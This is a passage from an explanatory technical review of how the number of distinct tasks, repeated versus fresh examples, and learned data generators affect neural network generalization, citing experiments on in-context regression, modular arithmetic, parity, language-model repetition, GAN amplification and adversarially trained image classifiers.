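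The same problem appeared on real databases. When the network had trained on 8, 16 or 32 synthetic databases, its loss on real ones tended to rise with more training tokens. With more databases, extra tokens helped until the loss levelled off. Kothapalli and colleagues attribute this plateau to the difference between synthetic and real data.

This experiment does not fully separate the effects of limited variety from those of ordinary repetition. With 32 billion tokens drawn from eight databases, each database supplied four billion, so the network probably processed many of the same cells repeatedly. Showing that a lack of scenarios can do harm by itself requires an experiment in which no example repeats.

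### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran such an experiment on in-context learning, the ability of a network to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Each input is a sequence of up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and

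y = w · x + noise

The hidden list of weights w is the task. The network has to work out w from the earlier pairs and predict the next y.

Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of M tasks. They generated each training sequence by picking one of these tasks and drawing new inputs and noise. In the standard run, the network trained on 128 million different sequences. By the usual measure it could not overfit, because every training sequence was already a new sample from the same M tasks.

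There are two ideal ways to solve the problem. A network that has memorised the M tasks can compare each one with the pairs so far and average them according to how well they fit:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)²/2σ²)

where σ² is the noise variance. This gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks. A network that has learned the general rule instead uses ridge regression, which works for any task:

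ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs so far, y contains the corresponding outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Since both solutions are known, Raventós and colleagues could check which one a trained network resembled.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memorising solution. It did very well on new sequences from the training tasks but badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks increased, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression, and at 32,768 tasks it solved new ones about as well as the ideal method.

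Increasing the number of sequences per task showed that the threshold lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more sequences made the network more like the memorising solution and worse on new tasks. Above it, more sequences brought the network closer to ridge regression. This is surprising because memorising all the tasks would still have given a lower training loss.

Below the threshold, unlimited fresh samples worsened generalisation to new tasks, even though training and test error on the simulator's own distribution were the same. A standard test set from the simulator would not have revealed the problem.

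A smaller transformer, with half as many layers and half the width, had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth of the larger one's. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. A larger network can therefore need more scenarios, whereas in Procgen larger networks generalised better from the same 500 levels.

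The required number of training tasks roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of values in x, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. The volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of values in x, so the network did not need training tasks close to every possible new one.

### Whether generalisation lasts

A rough calculation casts doubt on the idea that the threshold is where the network runs out of room to memorise tasks. The larger transformer has about 1.6 million weights in its main layers, which could hold about 5.7 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. If it stored 32,768 tasks of eight numbers each, it would have about 22 bits per number, more than enough for an accurate copy. This does not rule out a capacity limit, because the network also needs parameters to compare and retrieve the tasks.

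Later work suggests there are two thresholds with different causes. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from K Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The network can either identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use memorised probabilities, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

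When K was below the lower threshold, the network learned to memorise before it developed the full general method. Above that threshold, the general method developed first, but if K was still below the upper threshold, further training eventually replaced it with memorisation, even though the network kept receiving new sequences. This resembles the race between memorising and generalising that Song and Ye described for division modulo a prime.

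The general method lasted longer as K approached the upper threshold K₂. Its duration was roughly proportional to

1/(K₂ − K)²

so halving the distance to the threshold made it last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues suggest that above K₂ the network cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains, and generalisation then lasts indefinitely.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same switch back to memorisation in three kinds of task, including linear regression. They explain it as a trade-off in which memorising fits the training tasks better but requires a more complex solution as the number of tasks grows. Longer training gives more weight to the better fit. In their account, the time before the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

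This casts doubt on any threshold measured in a run of limited length, because a network that seems to be safely above it may not have trained long enough to start memorising. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for four times as long and found the same threshold, but it might still change after a hundred times as long. Whether a finite number of tasks can guarantee lasting generalisation is still an open question. A simulator that draws a new task for every sequence avoids this problem, because there is no fixed set of tasks to memorise.

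*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the threshold persists when the training tasks have more structure, so it does not seem to be specific to evenly distributed tasks. The paper also found that the threshold's position does not depend on the test tasks.

However, a large number of tasks is not enough if they are all alike. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents tasks as points on a sphere and trains only on those within a certain angle of one pole. When the angle was too small, the network learned a specialised solution that failed near the opposite pole. It began to generalise across the whole sphere at about 120 degrees, whatever the sphere's dimension. On an ordinary sphere, the region within 120 degrees of a pole covers three-quarters of the surface.

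### Which quantity has to be unlimited

Overfitting depended on the number of games for AlphaGo's value network, the number of levels for CoinRun, and the number of tasks for in-context regression. In each case, this was the number of independent samples of whatever would be new at test time.

The answer therefore depends on what the network is meant to do. An agent trained on unlimited CoinRun levels can handle new CoinRun levels, but it has trained on only one game. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) shows formally that adding tasks within one environment improves expected performance in that environment. Performance across environments is an average over a distribution of environments, and the added tasks do not sample that distribution.

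Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, trained four language models on reasoning problems generated by programs. Each program can generate an unlimited number of problems of one type, such as arrays to sort or Sudoku puzzles. They trained separate copies of each model on problems from 1, 4, 16 or 256 programs, with otherwise identical settings, then tested them on problems from 50 other programs. All four models did better with each increase in the number of training programs.

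The amount of data cannot explain the difference, because even the models trained on one generator had an unlimited supply of problems. However, the comparison depends on which generator was used alone, since each larger collection included the smaller ones. An unlimited supply of problems can also stop being useful. When Zeng and colleagues kept a generator at a low difficulty, the model eventually mastered even its hardest problems and had nothing more to learn from it.

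Other experiments held the number of examples fixed. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training a language model on 20,000 programming problems of one type with training it on 20,000 spread over four types. Using four types improved the model's results on mathematics problems, although all the training problems were about programming.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeliveryGym*, trained a model as a courier in simulated cities, using 2,400 practice shifts in every run. Training in eight cities instead of one raised its income on the test maps by 61%. Within a single city, increasing the pool of possible shifts from 200 to 144,000 raised income by 47%.

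Part of that second gain is hard to interpret. Going from 3,200 possible shifts to 144,000 still added 11%, even though 2,400 practice shifts can use at most 2,400 of them. The larger pool presumably helped by reducing repeats, and chance may account for some of the difference.

More scenarios are not always the best use of a fixed budget, because some tasks require several examples of each. To recognise a person, a network has to learn what stays the same when the pose and lighting change. *DigiFace-1M* (2022) divided 500,000 synthetic face images between identities in different ways and measured average accuracy on five standard face-recognition tests:

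| Identities with 50 images each | Identities with 5 images each | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | 81.53% |
| 4,000 | 60,000 | 82.95% |
| None | 100,000 | 81.64% |

The mixture did best. Using ten times as many identities, with a tenth as many images of each, made almost no difference, although even the smallest set had 10,000 identities.

Human work often limits the supply of scenarios. A computer can generate an unlimited number of arrays to sort, but Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 of their problem generators by hand. They tried having language models write the generators, but found it difficult to get clear instructions, varied problems and reliable checking without human help. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) automates a similar step by generating small applications for training agents that operate graphical interfaces. Performance rose steadily as the number of training environments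 grew from 240 to 480 and then to 969, but the 149 test environments were synthetic too. Generating more environments also cannot supply kinds of situation outside the generator's range.

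## Experiments in which fresh data fails or learns more slowly than repeated data

In some experiments, networks trained on fresh examples do worse than networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set, even though the simulator is exact, every problem is drawn independently, and the test problems come from the same distribution. A shortage of scenarios therefore doesn't explain these results. The fresh-data networks have no generalization gap, and they aren't too small for the task, because networks of the same design succeed with repeated data, so the remaining explanation is optimisation error.

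### Arithmetic with reused examples

Charton and Kempe trained transformers on problems whose answers a program can compute. They fixed the total number of examples each network processed and varied how many were distinct. In one task, a network with 35 million parameters receives two whole numbers between 1 and a million and has to give their greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both. Always answering 1 would be correct for about 61% of random pairs, so they tested 1,000 pairs for each divisor from 1 to 100 and counted how many of these divisors the network had learned.

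After about a billion training examples, networks trained on 25 million distinct pairs, each used about 42 times, correctly predicted 62 divisors on average. Networks trained on 50 million pairs correctly predicted 60, and those trained on 100 million correctly predicted 37. Networks given new pairs at every step correctly predicted only 27.

Very small sets caused overfitting. With one million pairs, the test loss began to rise and the networks stopped improving at 21 divisors, while with five million pairs they reached about 38. But networks trained on one or five million pairs learned fastest at first. After 30 million examples, they had learned 20 divisors and all the others had learned 13. The best number of distinct pairs rose with longer training, reaching 10 million at 150 million examples and 25 million from 450 million onwards.

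The contrast was sharper when the task was to multiply two such numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Each network processed 600 million examples:

| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy | Networks reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
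| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The fresh-data networks always answered 0, the most common remainder, which is right about 3% of the time. Bad luck is an implausible explanation, because if each network had the same 28% chance of success as those with 50 million examples, all 30 would fail in only about one in 19,000 repeats of the experiment. When Charton and Kempe extended some runs to two billion examples, five of 19 networks with 100 million distinct examples learned the task, using each example about 20 times, but none of the 19 fresh-data networks did.

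A rough calculation suggests that the smallest sets failed because the network could memorize them. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a network with 35 million parameters can store about 126 million bits. A random remainder modulo 67 carries about six bits, so the network can store roughly 21 million of them. That falls between the 10 million examples on which every network overfitted and the 25 million on which some learned the rule. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Song and Ye's lower figure would leave room for fewer than five million remainders. Capacity also doesn't explain why 100 million examples were too many.

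In another task, the networks had to calculate the eigenvalues of a 10-by-10 matrix, which describe how the matrix stretches space. In earlier work with fresh data, Charton had needed eight-layer transformers for this. With repeated data, four of 30 four-layer networks reached 99% accuracy, while none of the five trained on fresh data learned anything. Those five failures are weak evidence by themselves, because five networks would all fail about half the time even if each had a four-in-30 chance of success. The result is more convincing because four-layer networks had also failed in the earlier work.

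### A small repeated set among fresh examples

Training on a mix of repeated and fresh data also works. Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of all training examples from a fixed set of 50,000 pairs of numbers and generated the rest anew. After 600 million examples, these networks could identify 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 for networks trained only on fresh pairs. Each fixed pair came up about 3,000 times, or once in every 200,000 examples. For multiplication modulo 67, 58% of networks learned the task completely when a quarter of their training data came from a repeated set of 2.5 million examples.

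Choosing easy pairs or pairs with rare divisors to repeat gave at best a slight improvement over choosing at random, and swapping the repeated set for a new one after 10 to 100 repetitions made no difference. But the networks failed to learn when each batch came entirely from the repeated set or entirely from the rest, instead of mixing the two.

Changing the mix of problems can help more than repeating them. Charton previously trained networks on data with more small numbers and more of the rarer divisors, and they learned 91 divisors without a special repeated set. The result of 27 divisors from fresh data therefore applies only to evenly distributed pairs, and whoever controls the simulator can change that distribution.

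### Parity and the missing signal

Why should a network make no progress when every gradient is correct on average? A problem called sparse parity shows how this can happen. Each input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of the values at k hidden positions:

y = product of xᵢ over the hidden positions i

Suppose each string has four positions and the label is x₁ · x₂. A learner that guesses x₁ · x₃ has one of the two positions right. Its guess matches the label only when x₂ = x₃, which is true for 8 of the 16 possible strings, so its accuracy is 50%. A guess with neither position right is also 50% accurate, so accuracy doesn't improve until both positions are right.

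With 50 positions, three of them hidden, there are 19,600 possible sets. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so after 20 examples usually only the right one is left. The obstacle is computation rather than data. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that methods which learn from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, need a number of steps that grows roughly as n^k, where n is the length of the string and k is the number of hidden positions. With three hidden positions, doubling the length of the string multiplies the number of steps by about eight.

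Neural networks can still learn small cases from fresh batches. Barak and colleagues tried strings of 10 to 30 values with two to four hidden positions. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps across a wide range of network designs and batch sizes. For most designs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly.

Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that the weights move steadily towards the hidden positions while the loss and accuracy barely change. They also found evidence that such a curve does not come from a random search that finally gets lucky. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time a network needed depended mainly on its initial weights, and much less on which examples it received.

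A network training on fresh data may therefore still be learning even when its loss curve is flat. The networks that were still answering 0 after two billion multiplications may have been stuck, or they may have been learning too slowly to change their accuracy.

### How a small sample can speed up learning

*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) used parity to work out how repetition could help. Strings with 20 positions have 1,048,576 possible values, so the researchers could train on all of them at every step and follow the exact gradient of the population loss. With six hidden positions, training this way took more than 2,000 steps. Training on a random sample of 16,384 strings took 1,500 steps and about a hundred times less computation, because each step processed far fewer strings.

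In this comparison, the sample helped because its averages differed from those of the full population. Noise from random batches and differences in how often each example was used per step can't explain the result, because both runs used their whole dataset at every step.

Liu and colleagues analysed the mechanism in a network with a single hidden unit and a parity with two hidden positions among d:

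f(x) = a · ½(w · x)² − 1

The weights w have to learn the hidden positions, and a is the output weight. The gradient for w contains the factor a, which starts close to zero, so w hardly changes until a has grown.

The growth of a depends on the average of y · ½(w · x)². Over all possible strings, this average equals w₁w₂ if the first two positions are the hidden ones. The initial w has length 1 spread over d positions, so w₁w₂ is about 1/d in size. In a random sample of N strings, chance adds an error of about 1/√N to the average. When N is smaller than d², this error is larger than the true average, so a grows faster on the sample than on the full population. With d = 100 and N = 400, for example, the true average is about 0.01 and the error is about 0.05, so a grows roughly five times as fast on the sample.

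Once a is large enough, w receives a strong gradient, and training can switch to the full population to find the right positions. Liu and colleagues proved that this two-stage method needs about (Nd)^(1/4) steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, with a probability that does not shrink as the problem grows. Training on the full population throughout takes about √m steps, where 1/m is the variance of the initial a. The two-stage method is faster when m is much larger than d².

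In this account, the sample's contribution comes mostly from chance in how it was drawn and depends little on the correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the small set random labels, training on it briefly, and then switching to the full data with true labels. Learning sped up about as much as when the small set had true labels.

When the first layer's initial weights were made smaller and the later layers' larger, training on the full population worked as well on parity as training on the small sample. Using a higher learning rate for the first layer than for the second also removed most of the difference. In transformers trained on fresh batches, the best initial scale for the weights that control attention was eight times the default. Learning from fresh data was slow here because the usual settings suited it badly, whereas small samples worked over a wider range of settings.

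### Networks that settle for an easy answer

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) used a different remedy successfully in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. They gave a two-layer transformer sequences containing four strings of five symbols. In some sequences each string was followed by its first symbol, and in others by its last. The transformer then had to complete a fifth string by the same rule. In one set of runs, both rules were equally common throughout. In the other, 90% of the early sequences used the last symbol, and that share then fell gradually to half.

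| Training data | Equal mixture throughout | Uneven mixture at first |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 fixed sequences, repeated | 22 of 100 networks generalised | 100 of 100 |
| 20,000 new sequences every epoch | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

With the equal mixture, networks quickly learned to copy either the first or the last symbol, which is right half the time. Most networks trained on the fixed sequences then memorised the training answers. Networks trained on fresh sequences could not memorise answers, and none learned within the 120 epochs to tell which rule applied. Bruijns and colleagues suggest that partial memorisation may help a network find the general solution. The order of the data had a far larger effect than repetition, and ordering also helped with fresh data.

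Goliński, Wood and Rainforth (2019), in *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration*, met a similar problem in statistical inference. Their networks take an observation, such as two measurements of a tumour, and propose likely values for the unknown quantities behind it. When every batch came fresh from the simulator, the networks often learned to ignore the observation and propose values from the prior, the distribution assumed before any measurement. The team therefore adopted a compromise that Paige and Wood had introduced in 2016. They trained on a fixed simulated dataset until the validation error rose or 30 epochs had passed, then generated a new one. They describe this as very important for effective training but give no figures comparing it with training on fresh batches.

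The networks that always output 0, copied a symbol at random or proposed values from the prior had all learned the best answer possible without using some essential part of the input. This failure is easy to distinguish from overfitting because the training loss also stays high.

Unstable training is a separate problem. *Estimating "Realized" Skewness using Convolutional Neural Network* trains a network on simulated five-minute price changes, using a year of them to estimate the volatility of monthly returns and how lopsided those returns are. The loss zigzagged when every batch was entirely new, which the paper attributes to noisy gradients and forgetting. Larger batches or smaller steps might have helped as much as carrying over old data, so this does not show that the network needed repetition. Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues got better results on a related problem by replacing their simulated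 data every epoch.

### Repetition in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text show no comparable benefit. According to *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four epochs on the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. Their fitted formula for the amount of fresh text that would match K epochs over N tokens is

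N′ = N · (1 + 15.39 · (1 − e^(−(K−1)/15.39)))

By this formula, four epochs are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, sixteen are equivalent to 10.6 times as much, and no number of epochs is equivalent to more than 16.4 times as much. The multiple never exceeds the number of epochs, so repeated text can at best match the same amount of fresh text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* disputes only the fixed limit. In its language-model runs, the number of epochs at which the benefit levelled off grew with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

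In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closely resembling Charton and Kempe's mixture experiment but got the opposite result. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text that was 90% fresh. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents, which they repeated from a few times to thousands of times while keeping the total amount of training fixed.

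Repetition did the most damage when the pool of repeated data was of intermediate size. For the largest model, the worst pool had about 4.5 million tokens, repeated about 155 times. At worst, repetition raised the loss by only 1.0 to 4.2%, depending on the model and the length of training. But loss falls slowly as training grows, so for the largest model the increase was equivalent to wasting a third of the computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the same peak in loss in a linear regression with duplicated examples, and attribute it to a trade-off between fitting the duplicates and predicting everything else. A large pool repeated a few times is almost fresh, and a tiny pool takes little capacity to memorise.

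*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) examines the case where text has run out but computing power has not. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained repeatedly on a fixed set of one billion tokens. With batches of 512 sequences, validation loss was lowest after eight epochs. With batches of 64, it kept falling until epoch 20 and reached a lower minimum, probably because the noisier gradients discouraged overfitting. Repetition is useful here, but only as a substitute for text that isn't available.

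Min also varied how exact the repetition was, using batches of 512:

| What stayed the same in every epoch | Lowest validation loss | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences, batches and their order | 3.205 | 8 |
| Sequences only | 3.124 | 8 |
| Documents only, joined into new sequences | 3.064 | 24 |

The more the repeated text varied, the better the model did. Charton and Kempe drew nearly the opposite conclusion from arithmetic, where they suspect the benefit comes from processing exactly the same example several times.

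### What differs between the settings

The most likely reason for the contrast is the kind of pattern the network has to find. In parity or multiplication modulo 67, predictions improve little or not at all until the network has found most of the rule. Text contains many partial patterns, such as common words, stock phrases and grammar, so the loss falls from the first steps and fresh examples are useful immediately. Liu and colleagues suspect that repetition speeds up learning only where the loss is not convex and finding the rule takes far more computation than data. They expect no such gain in linear regression.

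Label noise probably matters too. Arithmetic answers are exact, as are the collision amplitudes that networks could train on thousands of times without harm. The next word in a document and the origin of a jet are both partly unpredictable, and for jets, training on repeated data took far more computation than training on fresh data. Web text also contains many quotations and copied passages, so even a single pass over it includes some repetition. Charton and Kempe think language models may already be getting some of the benefit of repetition this way.

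Repetition can also help language models, not only models trained on arithmetic. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kopiczko and colleagues in which language models that had finished their main training were trained further on mathematics and coding problems. For the same amount of computation, more epochs on fewer problems gave better results. This fits the idea that repetition helps with structured reasoning, although the models had already learned a great deal from their main training.

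Liu and colleagues' mechanism may not explain all of Charton and Kempe's results. It works early in training, and Liu and colleagues' networks could train on the small set alone before moving to the full data. Charton and Kempe had to mix repeated and fresh examples in each batch. Nobody knows how a network benefits from an example that it last processed 200,000 examples earlier.

The remedies do not work reliably across tasks either. Normalising the quantities that transformers use to compute attention nearly closed the gap between fresh and repeated data on parity but slowed learning on modular addition. Liu and colleagues did not try their remedies on greatest common divisors, eigenvalues or multiplication modulo 67, so a 35-million-parameter transformer with better initial weights might still learn those tasks from fresh examples alone.

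## Studies using generators that were themselves trained on data

Charton and Kempe's program can generate unlimited correct multiplication problems because it contains the rules of arithmetic. A learned generator is instead a model fitted to a finite set of real examples. It can produce unlimited new examples that resemble the real ones, but any information about the world in these new examples comes from the generator's training data and the assumptions its designers built in.

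### The limit set by the training data

Suppose someone rolls a loaded die 100 times and gets 20 sixes. A generator fitted to those rolls produces a six 20% of the time. A million generated rolls would be enough to estimate the generator's rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, but they would add no information about the die, whose true rate could easily be 16% or 24%.

The general rule is a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. No way of processing data can increase the information the data contain about their source. In symbols,

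I(world; generated samples) ≤ I(world; training data)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality applies whenever the generated samples depend on the world only through the training data. More samples therefore cannot correct the generator's own errors. This applies even to CIFAR-5m, whose pictures came from a model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

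Generated data can still be useful. Correct assumptions in a generator add information. If a small sample leaves a gap in the middle of a smooth distribution, a generator that assumes smoothness will fill it, probably correctly. Many generators have also learned from outside data, as when a text-to-image model has trained on far more pictures than its user has. Finally, the inequality limits how much information the data contain, but a particular network may extract much less than that. A classifier trained directly on 50,000 photographs may miss much of the information in them and do better with samples from a generator fitted to the same photographs.

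### Measuring the gain on known distributions

Particle physicists want to simulate a modest number of collisions accurately and generate the rest with a fast network. According to *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026), this works only if the network amplifies its training set, meaning that a large generated set is closer to the true distribution than the training set is. Otherwise, the original simulations are more precise than any number of generated ones.

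Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, measured amplification on distributions they had chosen themselves. They drew 100 numbers from a distribution with two equal bell-shaped peaks and trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on them. In a GAN, one network generates examples while another learns to tell them from real ones. To score the result, they split the number line into N intervals, each with a true probability of 1/N, and computed

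error = (1/N) · Σ (xⱼ − 1/N)²

where xⱼ is the share of points in interval j. For n real points the expected error is (N − 1)/(N²n), which halves when n doubles. The error of a generated set therefore translates directly into an equivalent number of real points.

The error fell as the GAN produced more points, then levelled off somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. A set of 10,000 generated points was as accurate as 150 to 500 real points, depending on the number of intervals. Butter and colleagues compared this with fitting the correct formula, two bell curves with five unknown parameters, to the same 100 points. With 50 intervals, that fit was as accurate as nearly 1,000 real points. Assuming that formula is much stronger than assuming smoothness.

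They repeated the test in more dimensions. The amplification factor is the equivalent number of real points divided by the number of training points.

| Distribution | Training points | Regions | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks, one dimension | 100 | 50 | Above 5 |
| Ring, two dimensions | 100 | 49 | Slightly above 3 |
| Shell, five dimensions | 500 | 243 | Nearly 4 |
| Shell, five dimensions | 500 | 7,776 | About 25 |

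Reaching the factor of 25 took more than 100,000 generated points. With 7,776 regions and only 500 training points, most regions contain no training data, so nearly any sensible interpolation improves on the raw sample.

The gain is confined to such fine detail. *Calomplification* (2022) tested a generator trained on 1,000 simulated particle showers and found that it added no global information, such as a better estimate of a mean. In the two-peaked example, the mean of 100 points has a standard error of 0.41, and a GAN trained on those points will roughly reproduce the error in their mean. The benefit of generating more points also falls quickly. In an example from *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), the first 100 generated points are worth as much as 100 real ones, but the next 900 together are worth only another 100.

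In *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, Watts and Crow (2024) conclude that a generator can increase the number of events while the information they contain stays the same. In their analysis, the larger sample can improve statistical significance but not the resolution of the measured variables.

### Image classifiers trained on generated pictures

Text-to-image models bring in outside data. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023), Fan, Chen and colleagues used three of them (Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse) to make training pictures for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested the resulting classifiers on real photographs. They first compared 54 combinations of model, prompt and guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. A high guidance scale makes objects easy to recognise but the pictures too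 similar. A lower setting than usual worked best for training classifiers.

The loss on real photographs followed a power law as the number of generated training pictures grew from 125,000 to about four million, and then the curve flattened. Fan and colleagues suspected that the classifier was too small, and a larger one extended the trend to about eight million. Even with the best settings, loss fell more slowly with generated pictures than with real ones, mainly because the generators could not draw certain classes of object. Performance on those classes stayed poor as the number of pictures grew, although for some other classes generated pictures scaled better than real ones.

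When tested on sketches and artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes, a classifier trained on enough pictures generated by Muse beat one trained on the real ImageNet photographs. Muse had probably learned from a wider range of styles than ImageNet contains.

Fan and colleagues then trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. They took real captioned pictures from the web and used Stable Diffusion to generate a second picture for each caption. The table gives the average accuracy on 15 classification datasets, none of which the models had trained on.

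| Captions | Generated pictures | Real pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 16 million | 33.9% | 49.8% | 51.9% |
| 128 million | 42.9% | 62.3% | 63.4% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

Training on 371 million generated images gave slightly worse results than training on 16 million real ones. Adding generated images to real ones helped a great deal when there were few captions, but hardly at all when there were many.

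These generators date from 2023 or earlier, and a generator that could draw the missing objects would remove the main cause of the shortfall. Fan and colleagues also used the generators without fine-tuning them. They cite a 2023 study by Azizi and colleagues that fine-tuned a text-to-image model on ImageNet, then improved classification by adding the model's images to the real ones.

### Generated images against robust overfitting

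Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer even when someone has altered the input to fool it. At each training step, an algorithm looks for the small change to each picture that most increases the loss, and the network trains on the altered picture. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, the attack may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked pictures that the network still classifies correctly.

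This kind of training is prone to severe robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy eventually drops sharply on test pictures while it keeps rising on training pictures. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this with pictures from a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. They used a model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training photographs. Each batch was 30% real and 70% generated, and every run had 400 epochs of 50,000 pictures, so each run used generated pictures about 14 million times. The second column is calculated from that figure.

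| Generated pictures | Average uses of each | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 3 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | Less than 1 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

A supply of 500,000 generated pictures was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, even though the network used each of them about 28 times and each real photograph about 120 times. Increasing the supply to 50 million added less than two percentage points, partly because a training run of this length could use at most about 14 million of them.

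Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network's limited capacity and recommend larger networks and longer training. With 20 million generated pictures and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated pictures, going from 400 to 800 epochs brought no improvement. Their best network, with 267 million parameters and 50 million generated pictures, reached 70.69%.

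Since the diffusion model had no outside data, the ten-point rise in best accuracy came from better use of the same 50,000 photographs. A generator trained on outside data can raise accuracy further. On TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet, a generator trained on the dataset's own images raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, a training run of the same length reached 31.30%.

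### Where the benefit of generated images flattens

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws to adversarial training in which the network used nearly every generated picture only once. Their networks had 6 to 316 million parameters and trained on up to 100 million pictures. They also varied the quality of the generator, measured by its FID, a distance between the distributions of generated and real pictures. Zero is a perfect score, and their generators ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. One of their formulas is

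L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′, with E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε

B′ depends on the FID in the same way. The irreducible loss E′ was 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect generator. By this fit, a seventh of this loss comes from the generator's imperfections. A second formula gave 0.55 and 0.52, which would make the generator's share much smaller.

The perfect generator in these fits represents an unlimited supply of real CIFAR-10 pictures, but an FID of zero does not guarantee such a supply. Wang and colleagues, for example, compute FID against the original training photographs, so a generator that only copied those photographs would get a perfect score but add no new ones.

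Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Their best network reached 73.71% after training on 500 million images, with one real image for every seven generated. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

The remaining 10% seems to be mostly a fault of the test. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would get all the other test pictures right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. Some attacks had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. The same scaling laws imply that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 pictures, so computing power would become the main obstacle long before the generator's quality did.

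A generator's internal representations, as well as its images, can help train a classifier. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from training the classifier to align its own representations with those of a diffusion model.

### Rewriting text that has run out

A common way to make synthetic data for language models is to have a model rewrite existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps when the rewriter has been trained on almost nothing beyond the original text. They started with five billion tokens of web text. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass over that text. The only outside data was 1,000 documents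 rewritten by a stronger model, which they used to train the rewriter to follow instructions.

Models trained on the original text alone began to overfit when the compute budget allowed more than three epochs. Adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run on the original text alone at every model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites among those tested was 13% when compute allowed three epochs and 71% when it allowed 24.

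Roberts and colleagues count the cost of rewriting as part of the budget:

C = 6ND + 4N_r · R · D

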